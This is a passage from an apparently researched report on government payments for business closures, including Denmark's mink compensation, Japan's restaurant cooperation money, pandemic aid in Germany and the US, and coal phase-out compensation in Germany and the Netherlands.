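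The parties settled the main terms in 2021. To estimate the lost profits of farmers who left the industry, the scheme used the average skin price from 2010 to 2019, excluding the best and worst years. This choice was worth a lot to farmers because prices in 2019 were the lowest of the decade. For example, a farm that produced 10,000 skins a year at a cost of 250 kroner each would make 827,500 kroner a year at the scheme's price of 332.75 kroner, but would lose 200,000 kroner a year at a price of 230 kroner.

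The Danish authorities defended the ten-year average by arguing that fur prices rise and fall in cycles, so a single bad year would understate what farms could earn. That is reasonable if prices were going to recover, but if demand for fur was in lasting decline, the formula paid some farmers for profits they would never have made.

The parties expected the total cost to be between 15.6 and 18.8 billion kroner. By early 2026 the estimate was 29.1 billion, according to Jyllands-Posten's *Sidste minkavlere må vente til 2028 for at få erstatningssag afgjort* (2026). The ministry's breakdown from September 2025, when the estimate was 29.0 billion, shows where the money was going.

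| Purpose | Expected cost (billion kroner) |
|---|---|
| Shutdown compensation for mink farmers | 13.3 |
| Shutdown compensation for dependent businesses | 4.0 |
| Other compensation, including the speed bonus | 4.3 |
| Demolition of farms | 4.3 |
| Administration | 3.1 |

Denmark set aside 420 million kroner, about 1.4 per cent of the total, for a speed bonus to get farmers to stop quickly. It spent far more on compensating them for having stopped.

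Payment has been slow. By the end of August 2025, the state had paid out about 10.1 billion kroner under the shutdown scheme (Ministeriet for Fødevarer, Landbrug og Fiskeri, *Spørgsmål nr. 1159 (alm. del)*, 2025). In October 2026, only 43 per cent of mink businesses had received their final shutdown compensation, and nearly 700 were still waiting (Ipsen, *Kun 43 procent af minkvirksomhederne har fået endelig nedlukningserstatning*, 2026). The authorities have to value each farm's costs and equipment, and they now expect to decide the last cases in the third quarter of 2028, almost eight years after the cull.

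Part of the latest delay comes from European Union rules. The approval for the payments expires on 1 April 2027, and Denmark cannot extend it. Officials have moved staff from final decisions to preliminary decisions on who is entitled to compensation, so that they can finish the preliminary ones before the deadline.

The halt has nevertheless lasted. The ban ended on 1 January 2023 and some farmers started again, but only seven farms were operating in October 2026. B.T.'s *Regeringen stopper al minkavl i Danmark* (2026) reports that the government decided that month not to seek an exemption from a coming European ban, so mink farming must end by August 2029. An earlier government estimated that closing the remaining farms would cost around 14 million kroner, though a few more farmers have started since then.

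Compensation probably contributed to this, because farmers who left the industry had to give the state their sheds and machinery, whereas Germany's utilities kept their closed plants. The cull had already destroyed the breeding lines, so restarting would have meant building a new farm and buying animals abroad. Low fur prices might have kept many farmers out anyway.

### Japan asks restaurants to close early

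Japan's government had even less power over restaurants than Denmark's had over mink farms in the infection zones. In the spring of 2020, the governors of Tokyo and other prefectures asked restaurants to close earlier in the evening, often at 8 pm. The requests carried no strong penalties. Several prefectures offered "cooperation money" to restaurants that agreed.

In April and May 2020, a restaurant in Tokyo could receive about 25,000 yen a day. Oikawa and Onishi (2024) explain in *Impact of financial support expansion on restaurant entries and exits* that governments raised the support to about two and a half times its original level between December 2020 and March 2021. During the state of emergency that began in January 2021, the usual rate was 60,000 yen a day.

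Restaurants generally had to cooperate for the whole of a request period to receive the money. In a 31-day period at 60,000 yen a day, a restaurant that had closed early for 30 days would lose 1.86 million yen by staying open late on the last. But once a restaurant had broken the rule, the payment no longer gave it a reason to close early for the rest of the month. Paying by the day would avoid this, but would weaken the penalty for each lapse.

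In February 2021, Japan's parliament added fines of up to 300,000 yen for restaurants that defied a formal order during a state of emergency. The maximum fine equaled only five days of cooperation money, so restaurants that qualified for the payments usually had much more to lose from missing them than from being fined.

The fine could do little to sway a business for which both it and the payment were small sums. In March 2021, Tokyo issued its first orders under the new law to 27 restaurants, 26 of them owned by the chain Global-Dining. The company had refused to close early, saying that the payments would not cover its costs. It obeyed the order but sued the Tokyo government for a symbolic 104 yen. In 2022 a court found the order unlawful, partly because the emergency had only a few days left, but awarded no damages.

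### Measuring closures from space

Hayakawa, Keola and Urata (2021), in *How Effective Was the Restaurant Restraining Order against COVID-19*, used satellite measurements of light at night because accounts showing which restaurants closed early take a long time to collect. They divided Greater Tokyo into squares about 500 metres wide and tracked the brightness of each from 2 January to 23 June 2020. They counted the restaurants in each square using an online map made by volunteers.

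Prefectures introduced and lifted their requests on different dates. Tokyo's ran from 11 April to 18 June, for example, and Ibaraki's from 22 April to 17 May. The researchers could therefore compare squares under a request with squares not under one on the same night. They used only places within a kilometre of a prefectural border, reasoning that both sides belong to the same commercial area and differ mainly in which governor's request applies.

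On average, the requests had no clear effect on light. Brightness generally fell only in squares with many restaurants, roughly 20 or more in the main analysis and 30 or more in a second, machine-learning analysis. Elsewhere it tended to rise, perhaps because people went home earlier and turned on their lights. But in squares where all the mapped businesses or facilities were of a single type, even one restaurant was enough for a small fall. Light in restaurant districts returned to normal once the requests ended.

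This is fairly good evidence that restaurants responded to the requests, because a general fear of the virus would have reduced light on both sides of a border, whereas the fall in light followed the dates of the requests. Separate requests for theatres, gyms and other venues to close had no measurable effect, and controlling for them did not change the result for restaurants.

The measurements are crude, though. The satellite recorded light mainly between 11 pm and midnight, so it missed restaurants that normally closed at nine. The map included only about a third of Tokyo's restaurants. The amount of light also doesn't show how many restaurants complied, because the light from one large restaurant that stayed open might exceed the light lost when several small ones closed.

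The study cannot separate the effect of the payment from that of the request. Hayakawa and colleagues recorded when each request applied but not what each prefecture paid. They wrote that restaurants expecting enough money "would certainly comply", but they did not test this assumption. The effect was similar when they left out Tokyo, so Tokyo's payments alone are unlikely to explain the result, but Kanagawa, which stayed in the sample, also paid. A better test would compare districts under the same request but with different payments.

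Many restaurants also had little to lose by closing, since household spending on eating out in April 2020 was about 56 per cent below its earlier average. A restaurant with no customers at 9 pm might have closed early after a polite request, or even without one. Payment would matter more once customers returned, but by the winter of 2020–21 the government was raising payments and discussing penalties at the same time, which makes their effects hard to separate.

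### Small bars, large chains and false closures

Japan's flat payments were quick to calculate but poorly matched to losses. At 60,000 yen a day, a business that closed early for 31 days would receive 1.86 million yen. A small bar whose profit fell by 20,000 yen an evening would lose 620,000 yen and come out 1.24 million ahead, while a large restaurant whose profit fell by 150,000 yen an evening would lose 4.65 million and still be 2.79 million short.

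This spends the money in the wrong places if the aim is compliance. The bar would have closed for a third of what it received, while the large restaurant, which could hold far more customers, still had good reason to stay open. In April 2021, governments began to tie payments to sales. Smaller firms in the areas with the tightest restrictions could receive between 40,000 and 100,000 yen a day, and large firms up to 200,000 yen, depending on how far their sales had fallen. These payments matched losses more closely, but officials had to check more records.

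Restaurant owners were already complaining that the money took months to arrive. A late payment does much less to help an owner afford to close when rent and wages are due this month, and a restaurant could reopen the same evening. Denmark's farmers faced a much longer wait, but they could not reopen because they had no animals left.

Some restaurants claimed the money and kept serving customers behind closed shutters. Officials could not visit every street each night, and applicants could prove that they had shortened their hours with as little as a photograph of a notice on the door. Satellite images would not reveal the cheating either, since a shuttered restaurant looks dark from above even with customers inside. A conditional payment rewards whatever officials can observe, and they can confirm that a herd has been killed much more easily than they can confirm that a bar is empty.

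### Restaurants that opened to be paid to close

New restaurants provide the clearest evidence that cooperation money changed behaviour. A restaurant in Tokyo could claim the money if it had opened before the restrictions began. For the restrictions from 8 January to 21 March 2021, a restaurant that opened on 7 January could collect 60,000 yen a day for 73 days, or 4.38 million yen in total.

Oikawa and Onishi tested whether the larger payments drew in new businesses. They collected official records of restaurant openings and closures and compared dine-in restaurants, which could claim the money, with other types of food business that could not. They also compared areas that paid with areas that did not. These comparisons help separate the effect of the payments from that of the pandemic.

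They found that the increase in payments led to more openings and fewer closures among eat-in restaurants. The effect was stronger where opening and running a restaurant was cheap, but it did not depend on how many customers an area was likely to offer. People who wanted to build a lasting business would presumably have considered that. The pattern suggests that some owners opened mainly to collect the money, and that the payments also kept some weak restaurants open.

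Opening a restaurant to claim the payments is moral hazard of the kind that the economic theory of compensation predicts. It shows that the payments were large enough to affect business decisions, but not how many existing restaurants closed early because of them. Owners who opened for the money had a strong incentive to close at 8 pm, so they could raise the share of restaurants obeying the request without reducing late-night dining.

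Oikawa and Onishi suggest paying only restaurants that already existed, or linking payments to sales. Denmark had used the first approach. To claim shutdown compensation, a farmer had to have had an active mink business on 15 June 2020, almost five months before the government announced the national cull, so nobody could start a mink farm in November to be paid for closing it. But a cut-off leaves newer businesses with nothing to gain by stopping, which matters most when the government cannot force them to.

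## General business aid during pandemic closures

Denmark and Japan paid particular businesses for stopping. Most other pandemic aid was less closely tied to closure orders and was mainly meant to keep firms in business. No study seems to have measured whether this general aid made firms more likely to obey an order to close. Nearly all the evidence concerns whether individuals stayed at home. If general aid does make closure orders easier to enforce, a government planning a shutdown could rely on it instead of designing a special payment.

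### Germany's November aid

Germany's aid for November 2020 worked much like a conditional payment, although its stated purpose was to save businesses from ruin. Under Bavaria's guideline, *Richtlinie für die Gewährung von außerordentlicher Wirtschaftshilfe des Bundes für November 2020* (Bayerisches Staatsministerium für Wirtschaft, Landesentwicklung und Energie, 2020), a business qualified only if the closure rules forced it to stop trading, with exceptions for hotels, event venues and certain suppliers. It also had to have existed before 1 October, so nobody could open a restaurant in November to collect the aid, as some owners in Japan seem to have done.

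The grant was 75 per cent of a business's revenue in November 2019, reduced in proportion if the closure lasted only part of the month. A closed business could earn up to 25 per cent of its November 2019 revenue without losing any aid. Each euro above that reduced the grant by a euro. The table shows the effect on a hotel that took €40,000 in November 2019. Hotels could still accept business travellers, but not tourists.

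| Revenue while restricted (€) | Grant (€) | Total (€) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 30,000 | 40,000 |
| 25,000 | 15,000 | 40,000 |
| 40,000 | 0 | 40,000 |

Once the hotel has taken €10,000, more guests bring it no more money, but it still has to heat and clean their rooms. Letting rooms to tourists illegally would therefore pay only if the hotel hid the income. Hiding it was risky, because a tax adviser or similar professional had to confirm most firms' figures and the state could reclaim the grant. Restaurants could lawfully earn more, because the calculation ignored takeaway sales.

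The aid probably also made lawsuits less attractive, because it ended when the closure order ended. Arbeitgeberverband Lüneburg's *Novemberhilfen Grundzüge der politischen Einigung zwischen BMF und BMWI* (2020), an outline of the scheme, notes that court rulings could change at short notice which businesses were closed. If the hotel expected only half its usual guests during the pandemic, winning in court would replace a €30,000 grant with €20,000 of revenue, before costs.

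In principle, this aid gave businesses an incentive to comply with closure orders. It is hard to tell whether it increased compliance, because Germany offered it to closed businesses across the whole country at once, leaving no similar group of unaided firms for comparison.

Payment was also slow. Firms that applied through an adviser received half the grant in advance, up to €50,000, and regular payments of the rest began in January 2021. The federal finance and economics ministries, BMF and BMWi (2020), initially capped grants at €1 million because larger ones needed the European Commission's approval. The government expected November's aid to cost up to €10 billion. Some firms had until September 2024 to submit final accounts, and the aid was not a legal entitlement at any stage. A hotel owner deciding in early November whether to obey therefore had to rely on the government's promise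 to pay.

### The Paycheck Protection Program

The main American scheme, the Paycheck Protection Program, had almost no connection to closure orders. Congress created it in March 2020 to lend to small businesses, in most industries those with fewer than 500 employees. Autor, Cho and colleagues (2022) explain in *The $800 Billion Paycheck Protection Program* that a firm only had to attest that the pandemic had substantially affected it. The firm could borrow ten weeks of payroll costs, up to $10 million, counting no more than $100,000 of any worker's annual pay.

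The government would forgive the loan if the firm spent at least 60 per cent of it on payroll and the rest on costs such as rent, kept as many staff as before, and cut wages by no more than a quarter. The firm had between 8 and 24 weeks to do this. A restaurant with a payroll of $30,000 a month could borrow about $69,000, whether it served diners indoors, sold takeaway or shut completely. In the simple model of a firm's choice, the firm received this money whether or not it obeyed, so the loan should have changed the decision only for firms that were short of cash.

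One rule did help firms that obeyed shutdown orders. A firm could have its loan forgiven without returning to full staffing if it could show in good faith that restrictions such as lockdowns prevented normal business. Without this exception, a restaurant that closed its dining room and had no work for its waiters might have had to repay part of its loan, while one that defied the order would not have.

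The program was very fast for government aid. Banks lent about $500 billion in two months, though they tended to serve existing customers first. Firms employing 94 per cent of small-business workers eventually borrowed, and total lending reached about $800 billion by mid-2021.

### Grants that helped firms stay open

General aid may even work against a closure order, because a firm with more cash can afford to keep trading. A Japanese study offers some evidence of this. In spring 2020 Japan introduced a business continuation subsidy of up to 1 million yen for self-employed people and 2 million for small companies. Whether or not it had closed, a business could claim the subsidy by showing that its sales in at least one month of 2020 had fallen by more than half from the year before.

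Kawaguchi, Kodama and Tanaka (2020), in *Small Business under the COVID-19 Crisis*, surveyed managers in May 2020 and analysed answers from 6,135 small businesses. They compared firms whose worst month was just past the 50 per cent threshold with firms that fell just short of it, since the two groups should otherwise be similar. Few managers knew yet whether they would get the grant, so the researchers asked them to estimate their chances of receiving it, as well as the chances that their business would survive until the end of the year.

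Going from no chance of a grant to certainty raised managers' expected chance of survival by an estimated 19.8 percentage points, a large effect when the average manager put that chance at 82 per cent. The estimate is scaled up from the difference between managers just past the cutoff and those just short of it. For example, if those just past it rated their chance of a grant 20 points higher and their chance of survival 4 points higher, the scaled effect would be 20 points. The standard error was 11.6 points, so the data are consistent with anything from a slight fall to a rise of more than 40 points. The estimate also measures what managers expected, not how many businesses survived.

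Managers who thought they were more likely to receive a grant were also less likely to suspend their business temporarily. Kawaguchi and colleagues suggest that the cash enabled firms to keep operating. Many of the firms had not been asked to close, so this doesn't show that any firm used a grant to defy a request. But a government paying firms to close would want the opposite effect. The prefectures' payments for closing had no similar cut-off, so the researchers could not measure their effect in the same way.

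The American results look similar, but they come from payroll records. Autor and colleagues compared small firms that received loans early with those that received them later. Among firms with fewer than 50 employees, early recipients had lost less employment to closures five weeks after the loan, by about 8 percentage points of their pre-pandemic employment. The study counted a firm as shut only if it paid nobody that week, so a restaurant that closed its dining room but kept paying its waiters would count as open. The loans clearly kept people on payrolls, but the study cannot show whether they kept dining rooms open or closed.

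### Whether money kept people at home

Researchers have studied individuals much more directly than businesses, partly because mobile phones record where people go. Their results may apply to a self-employed café owner who needs this week's takings to buy food, but they apply much less to a company with lawyers, shareholders and cash in the bank.

The largest effects of compensation on compliance appear in surveys that ask people what they would do. In the last week of February 2020, when Israel had five confirmed cases, Bodas and Peleg asked 563 adults whether they would obey an instruction to quarantine at home, in *Self-isolation compliance in the COVID-19 era influenced by compensation*. If the state made up their lost wages, 94 per cent said they would, but without compensation fewer than 57 per cent said so. In a new sample in the third week of March, when there were 677 confirmed cases,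 the figures were 95.5 and 71.4 per cent. The effect of compensation seemed to shrink as people became more afraid of the disease, but it remained large.

These figures probably exaggerate the effect. Respondents answered the paid version of the question first and the unpaid version immediately after, which encouraged them to treat the second as a chance to object. Most of those who no longer said yes were undecided, and in February only about 11 per cent changed their answer to no. Some of the undecided would surely have stayed at home if a doctor had told them to.

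Phone data show smaller effects. Aminjonov, Bargain and Bernard (2021), in *Gimme Shelter. Social Distancing and Income Support in Times of Pandemic*, used Google's records of workplace visits in 729 regions of 43 countries in Africa, Latin America and Asia. They compared richer and poorer regions of the same country on the same day, so that national events affected both. Under stay-at-home orders, workplace visits fell about 5.2 points less in poorer regions, with the pre-pandemic level set at 100. When the government also offered income support, that gap shrank by about 3.3 points.

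The effect was clear in low- and lower-middle-income countries but not in upper-middle-income ones, and it did not appear in Latin America. This fits the idea that unconditional money matters mainly to people who cannot otherwise afford to obey. However, governments chose when to start the support and may have introduced it alongside other measures that helped poorer regions.

Italy provides a cleaner test. In March 2020 its government gave municipalities €400 million for food vouchers. Every municipality received about €5.30 per resident, and those with average incomes below a threshold received an extra amount that rose steadily as income fell. Deiana, Geraci and colleagues (2022), in *Can relief measures nudge compliance in a public health crisis?*, looked for a change in people's movements at that threshold. In the week of the announcement, movement had fallen by about 60 percentage points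 on average. An extra 58 cents per resident reduced it by about 3 more points.

That is a surprisingly large effect for so little money, even considering that most of it went to poor households. Deiana and colleagues think people obeyed more readily because they saw the government's response as fair. They found an effect only in places with a strong civic culture, which supports this explanation. If they are right, a modest, visible gesture can improve compliance among people who already trust the state, but might have little effect on those who don't.

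Two studies of the American stimulus cheques, worth $1,200 per adult, reached opposite conclusions. Hsiao, Ko and Zhou (2022), in *Financial relief policy and social distancing during the COVID-19 pandemic*, found that after the first payments on 17 April 2020, the share of phones that stayed at home all day fell by roughly 6 to 9 per cent on weekdays, and by more at weekends, just after the money arrived. The pattern was similar when they used the dates on which states closed restaurants, gyms, cinemas and bars. They suggest that people went out to spend the money.

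Researchers in San Diego and Chicago found instead that people travelled less in counties where most residents had received their cheques than in counties where most were still waiting, as Times of San Diego reported. This comparison is more convincing than that of Hsiao and colleagues, who mostly contrasted the weeks before and after a single date, so warmer weather or growing impatience with lockdown could explain much of their result. But counties that received their cheques early may also differ from the others in other ways, so it would be unwise to rely heavily on either study.

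### Restaurants that defied dining bans

In late 2020, several American states banned indoor dining after most federal aid to restaurants had run out. Firms had received most of their Paycheck Protection loans in April and May. Even a firm that borrowed on 31 May and took the full 24 weeks had to finish spending the money by mid-November. Michigan's ban took effect on 18 November, and Minnesota's governor issued a similar order the same day. Congress did not fund another round of loans until 27 December.

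Some owners who had obeyed in the spring refused to close again in November. Troy Tank, who co-owned a Big Boy restaurant in Sandusky, Michigan, had closed during the first shutdown but said the business could go under if it closed again, according to Michigan Public's *Big Boy restaurant in Michigan's Thumb defies state health order* (2020).

Known defiance was small in scale. In Minnesota, more than 100 businesses publicly pledged to break the ban, according to Star Tribune's *Minnesota will suspend liquor licenses of two bars and restaurants* (2020), and an organiser said hundreds more were interested. The state's attorney general said officials had worked with more than 850 establishments that chose to comply. In Michigan, an activist group listed more than 60 restaurants in 33 counties as open in defiance of the ban, according to Anchorage Daily News' *Dozens of restaurants in Michigan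 defy virus restrictions* (2021). Those were a tiny share of the state's many thousands of restaurants.

Official counts are lower still. Daily Mining Gazette's *State is cracking down on indoor dining* (2021) reported that Michigan's health department fined 13 businesses in December, and Deadline Detroit reported that 31 retail liquor licences had been suspended since September. None of these figures measures compliance properly. Businesses that pledged to open may not have done so, and an activist group wants its movement to look large. Officials count only the businesses they catch, so they miss an unknown number of restaurants that quietly let in regular customers.

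Defiance could be very profitable because most competitors were closed. When Alibi Drinkery in Lakeville, Minnesota, reopened in December, it filled with customers, some of whom had driven an hour. This resembles the example of two rival firms, in which carrying on is most profitable when the other firm stops. Michigan's fines of up to $1,000 for each violation or day would not deter a restaurant that could earn more than that from a full dining room, so the threat to its liquor licence probably mattered more. Minnesota's penalties were much heavier, at up to $25,000 per occurrence (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *State of Minnesota enforcement authority and penalties for violations of executive orders*, 2020).

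The timing suggests that the lack of aid contributed to the defiance, and owners such as Tank gave financial reasons. But people had also become less willing to obey since the spring. Good Authority's *Stimulus funds really do keep people home, our research finds* cites a survey in which a third of Americans said they would refuse a new month-long stay-at-home order, up from 15 per cent in April. Some owners also objected on principle. The owner of Alibi Drinkery claimed a right to be in business and to let customers judge the risk for themselves. Others complained that large shops and airlines could keep operating, according to PYMNTS's *Failing Restaurants Risk Fines To Open Doors*. A grant might have kept Tank's restaurant closed, but it would not have answered these objections.

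Minnesota and Michigan both approved grants for affected businesses that December, but no one appears to have tested whether the grants reduced defiance. Michigan's activists still had more than 60 restaurants on their list at the end of January, after the state had approved its grants and Congress had funded new loans. The aid, which may not yet have been paid, did not end the defiance. It may have reduced it, but there is no way to tell without reliable earlier counts. A useful study would compare restaurants that received a grant with similar ones that narrowly missed out, using inspection records to see which opened illegally.

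### How much aid went where it wasn't needed

Paying nearly every small firm was expensive. Autor and colleagues estimate that only 23 to 34 per cent of the Paycheck Protection Program money lent in 2020 went to wages that workers would otherwise have lost. Most of the rest went to owners and shareholders, and about three-quarters of the benefit went to the richest fifth of households. Each job preserved for a year cost between $169,000 and $258,000.

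The Paycheck Protection Program was even more wasteful as a way of supporting closure orders, because much of the money went to firms that had not been ordered to close. According to Econlib's *COVID Paycheck Protection Program Promises Not Kept*, professional and technical services received around $65 billion, although their staff were the most able to work from home.

Germany's aid was better targeted because it went only to firms that the closures affected, but it could still pay too much. Bundesfinanzministerium's *Fragen und Antworten außerordentliche Wirtschaftshilfe Novemberhilfe* (2020) explains that the government chose a flat sum for simplicity and meant it mainly to cover fixed costs. Suppose a restaurant normally takes in €40,000 a month and spends €12,000 on food, €14,000 on wages and €8,000 on rent and other fixed costs, leaving a profit of €6,000. While it is closed, it buys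 no food, and its staff receive €9,000 in state short-time pay. The government deducts that €9,000 from a €30,000 grant, so the restaurant receives €21,000. After paying its fixed costs, it keeps €13,000, more than twice its usual profit.

Long-running aid can also keep weak firms going. Japan greatly expanded a subsidy for employers who put staff on paid leave, and bankruptcies fell to their lowest level since 1990. Fukuda and Yamamoto (2024), in *Ex-ante and ex-post evaluation of zombie firms arising from the EAS program*, found that most firms that applied early had been sound before the pandemic, but more than a year later their sales were weaker than those of similar firms that had not applied. They suspect that the subsidy let some firms put off necessary changes. The pandemic may also have hit the applicants harder in ways the survey did not capture.

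Autor and colleagues defend the American decision to put speed first. In March 2020 the government had no system for checking which small firms needed help, and building one would have delayed the loans. Firms that got their money even slightly earlier kept more of their staff. In 2021 Congress limited repeat loans to firms with fewer than 300 employees and a significant loss of revenue. This directed the money better, but the repeat loans had no visible effect on employment, perhaps because the recovery was already under way.

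Japan's continuation subsidy shows that aid can be both fast and selective. Applicants submitted a copy of the sales ledger they used for tax, which made lying risky, and usually received the money within two weeks. By the end of June 2020, two months after applications opened, more than 2 million applicants had received a total of about 3 trillion yen (roughly $30 billion). Such a simple test meant a harsh cut-off, and a firm whose sales were down 49 per cent in its worst month got nothing. Autor and colleagues recommend building the capacity to target aid before the next emergency. A government that plans a shutdown months ahead has time to do this, and could collect firms' accounts before issuing the order.

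## Coal phase-outs compared across countries

Governments that close coal power stations usually have years to plan, unlike governments in the pandemic. Many have announced both a closing date and money for those who will lose out, so coal offers the best data for comparing countries. Ambitious closure pledges are clearly associated with large compensation pledges, but the evidence that the payments cause closures is much weaker.

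### What counts as compensation

Nacke and colleagues searched laws, budgets and government plans for public money promised to anyone a coal phase-out would harm, and checked their list with experts. Of the 24 countries that had promised such money, only South Africa lacked a dated pledge to end coal power. The other 23 are just over half of all the countries with dated pledges, but they have only about 16 per cent of the world's coal capacity, because China and India have not pledged to end coal power.

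The $209 billion compensation total is based on a broad definition that includes payments to coal companies and workers, regional development funds, new wind and solar power, and aid to foreign governments. Most of this is relief. Five countries account for $191 billion of the total.

| Country | Pledged end of coal power | Planned payments ($ billion) | Main purposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 2030s | 66 | Plant and mine closures, regions, workers |
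| Indonesia | 2040s | 55 | Aid to the national government |
| Vietnam | 2040s | 43 | Aid to the national government |
| Poland | 2049 | 15 | Plant and mine closures, regions |
| South Korea | 2050 | 12 | Renewable energy and infrastructure |

The worldwide total is uncertain, with a range of $163 billion to $258 billion, and much of it has not been committed. Just Energy Transition Partnerships, through which richer countries help to fund the move away from coal in Indonesia, Vietnam and South Africa, make up $107 billion of the total. Donors had committed only $25 billion of this. The rest is an estimate that assumes support would continue until the pledged closing dates. Without the uncommitted partnership money, the worldwide total would be about $127 billion.

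Little of the money goes directly to workers. Excluding the partnerships, about 65 per cent is for regional development, 23 per cent for coal companies, and 6 per cent for unemployment benefits and retraining. Regional authorities may also spend some of their share on retraining. The researchers could quantify payments to companies in only six countries.

### Why ambitious pledges cost more

To compare pledges, Nacke and colleagues estimated how much carbon dioxide each would avoid by closing plants earlier than coal plants in that country usually retire. A plant that emits 4 million tonnes a year and closes ten years early avoids 40 million tonnes. Planned compensation averaged $37.50 per tonne avoided, which would be about $1.5 billion for this plant.

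The link between avoided emissions and compensation also held in a statistical analysis of 39 countries, 20 of which planned to pay nothing. Avoided emissions predicted payments better than any other factor the researchers tested, including the size of the coal industry, national wealth and access to foreign funding.

But ambition may be the cause of the payments rather than the result. Closing a large, young fleet early destroys more value than closing a few old plants, so owners are owed more compensation. Suppose two governments decide to end coal power for the sake of the climate, and each pays owners for the years of operation they lose. If one government's plants are five years from retirement and the other's are twenty, the second pays far more. Payment then tracks ambition closely, even though both governments had decided to close their plants before anyone mentioned money.

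Some payments are only loosely related to what a closure costs. Hungary's phase-out affects one power station, already more than 50 years old, and a small mining industry, yet its funding is about as large as Finland's or Portugal's. Part of the money comes from a European Union fund for regions that climate policy may hurt.

The data also record pledges rather than actual closures. Poland's pledge runs to 2049, and a government can announce a date that distant without closing anything soon. Nobody yet knows whether the countries that promised more money will be better at keeping to their dates.

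Nacke and colleagues used the average price of $37.50 per tonne of avoided emissions to estimate what similar payments would cost in China and India. Keeping global warming to 1.5°C would require China to avoid about 60 billion tonnes of emissions from coal power, which would cost roughly $2.2 trillion at that price.

| Country | Limiting warming to 1.5°C ($ trillion) | Limiting warming to 2°C ($ trillion) |
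|---|---|---|
| China | 2.2 (1.2–5.3) | 1.6 (1.0–4.8) |
| India | 1.0 (0.5–1.6) | 0.8 (0.5–1.3) |

If compensation for China and India were spread over the years until closure, each year's payments would roughly equal the world's official development aid, which was $176 billion in 2021. This estimate assumes that a price drawn mostly from Europe and a few aid agreements would still apply to emissions cuts about 15 times as large. Because it is based on compensation elsewhere, the least China and India would accept could be higher or lower.

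### Whether payment is necessary

The study's title calls compensation "necessary" for rapid coal phase-out. No large, ambitious pledge was made without it, which fits that claim, since governments that could not pay might never make such a pledge. University of Sussex's *To end King Coal's reign, must his loyal subjects get paid* (2020) describes a paper by other researchers who reached a similar view and recommended that governments be ready to pay plant operators billions of pounds to close early.

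*The cost of phasing out coal* (Nacke et al., 2023) describes critics who think that compensation for coal phase-outs burdens taxpayers, props up existing companies and may even prolong the phase-out. Delays could occur if owners hold out for an offer. The paper adds that countries expecting to receive compensation might build more coal plants in the meantime.

Even if some payment is necessary, the study does not show that governments must pay the owners. South Korea has one of the five most ambitious pledges, and all of its $12 billion is for renewable energy and low-carbon infrastructure. Coal companies might get some of that money by building wind farms, but they would not receive it for closing plants.

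The 20 pledging countries that plan no compensation show that governments can sometimes end coal power without it, but most of them had little coal to give up. Britain is the most useful example because it once depended heavily on coal. It closed its last coal power station in September 2024 and does not appear among the countries with compensation policies. By then its plants were mostly old, a carbon tax had made them expensive to run, and most of its miners had lost their jobs decades earlier. Britain therefore shows only that owners will close nearly worthless plants without compensation. The Netherlands has tried the harder task of closing new, still profitable plants without compensation.

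### Germany's payments to lignite producers

Germany's coal law of July 2020 set 2038 as the final date for coal power. The auctions and bans for other coal plants did not suit the big producers of lignite, a soft brown coal burned close to the mine, so the government negotiated with them directly. It planned to pay two companies €4.35 billion, according to EU Reporter's *Commission approves €2.6 billion state aid to RWE for early closure* (2023), with €2.6 billion going to RWE, in the west, and up to €1.75 billion to LEAG, in the east.

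RWE has a contract that pays it compensation in instalments until 2030. The European Commission did not give the required approval for the payment until December 2023. By then RWE had already closed five power plant units and stopped making lignite briquettes, according to its *European Commission approves compensation for early phase-out of coal* (2023). The company evidently did not need final approval to start closing plants.

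Enerdata's *EU Commission approves €2.6bn German support to RWE’s coal phase out* reports that the aid was deemed necessary because the plants were still profitable. Their profitability is a good reason to think RWE would not have closed them by choice, but it gives little indication of how RWE would have responded to a ban without compensation.

LEAG's lignite plants in eastern Germany will close in 2028, 2029, 2035 and 2038, according to Clean Energy Wire's *EU clears €1.75 billion compensation early coal plant closures eastern Germany*, so the payments did not secure an especially early end to lignite there. The west should finish by 2030. RWE's payment stayed at €2.6 billion despite the earlier date, so something other than a larger payment must have brought it forward.

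### Notice instead of cash in the Netherlands

The Dutch parliament banned coal from electricity generation in a law that took effect on 20 December 2019. *Evaluatie van de besluitvorming inzake de nadeelcompensatie naar aanleiding van het besluit* (Tjepkema, van Emmerik and van Drunen, 2024), an evaluation for the government, describes how the country's five coal plants were treated.

| Plant | Operator | Ban applies from | Payment for the ban |
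|---|---|---|---|
| Hemweg | Vattenfall | 1 January 2020 | €52.5 million |
| Amer | RWE | 1 January 2025 | None |
| Eemshaven | RWE | 1 January 2030 | None |
| Maasvlakte | Uniper | 1 January 2030 | None |
| Rotterdam | Onyx | 1 January 2030 | None |

The Hemweg power plant had to stop burning coal within two weeks. It was the least efficient plant, and a court had ordered the government to cut national emissions by the end of 2020. Hemweg's operator received cash because it had no transition period. The other operators received transition periods instead, which the minister responsible described to parliament as a form of "compensation in kind".

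Advance notice of a ban can preserve much of a plant's value for its owner. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, a plant that earns €100 million a year and would otherwise run for another 30 years is worth about €1.54 billion today. The first ten years of earnings account for €770 million of that, so a ban with ten years' notice leaves the owner with half the plant's value. Five years' notice leaves 28 per cent. The treasury pays nothing, but the plant goes on polluting until the notice runs out.

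RWE and Uniper did not think notice was enough. RWE (2021) said it objected only to the lack of compensation, not to the phase-out itself. It sought €1.4 billion. BNN Bloomberg (2022) reported that Uniper never disclosed the amount of its claim, but SOMO's *RWE’s arbitration case against Dutch state over coal ban inadmissible under EU* (2023) put the two claims at €2.4 billion in total, which would make Uniper's about €1 billion.

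Uniper and RWE both went to the Dutch courts and to international arbitration under the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investors in energy. Neither arbitration produced a ruling on compensation. Uniper withdrew its case at the request of the German government, which had taken over its failing parent company. In July 2023 Germany's Federal Court of Justice confirmed that the treaty was not a valid basis for these arbitrations under European law. RWE asked to withdraw that October, according to Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat's *Brief van de Minister voor Klimaat en Energie* (2023).

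The companies also lost in the Dutch courts. A district court rejected their claims in November 2022, and the appeal court, Gerechtshof Den Haag (2025), ruled against Uniper on 24 June 2025. The appeal court gave the ten-year notice only "some weight". It relied mainly on its finding that Uniper should have foreseen a ban when it made its final decision to build the €1.6 billion plant in April 2009. As early as 2005, a minister had warned that a coal plant built then would last until about 2050 and would not be allowed to emit any carbon dioxide by that time. Uniper had expected to capture the plant's emissions and store them underground, but never did. The judges concluded that any loss was a normal business risk, even if the plant had to close.

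Dutch judges also rejected Uniper's argument that the coal ban amounted to expropriation. They reasoned that the company might be able to convert its plant and, if not, would still have a long lease on valuable port land. On the same day, the Court of Appeal in The Hague ruled against RWE over the Amer plant, which RWE had gradually converted to biomass.

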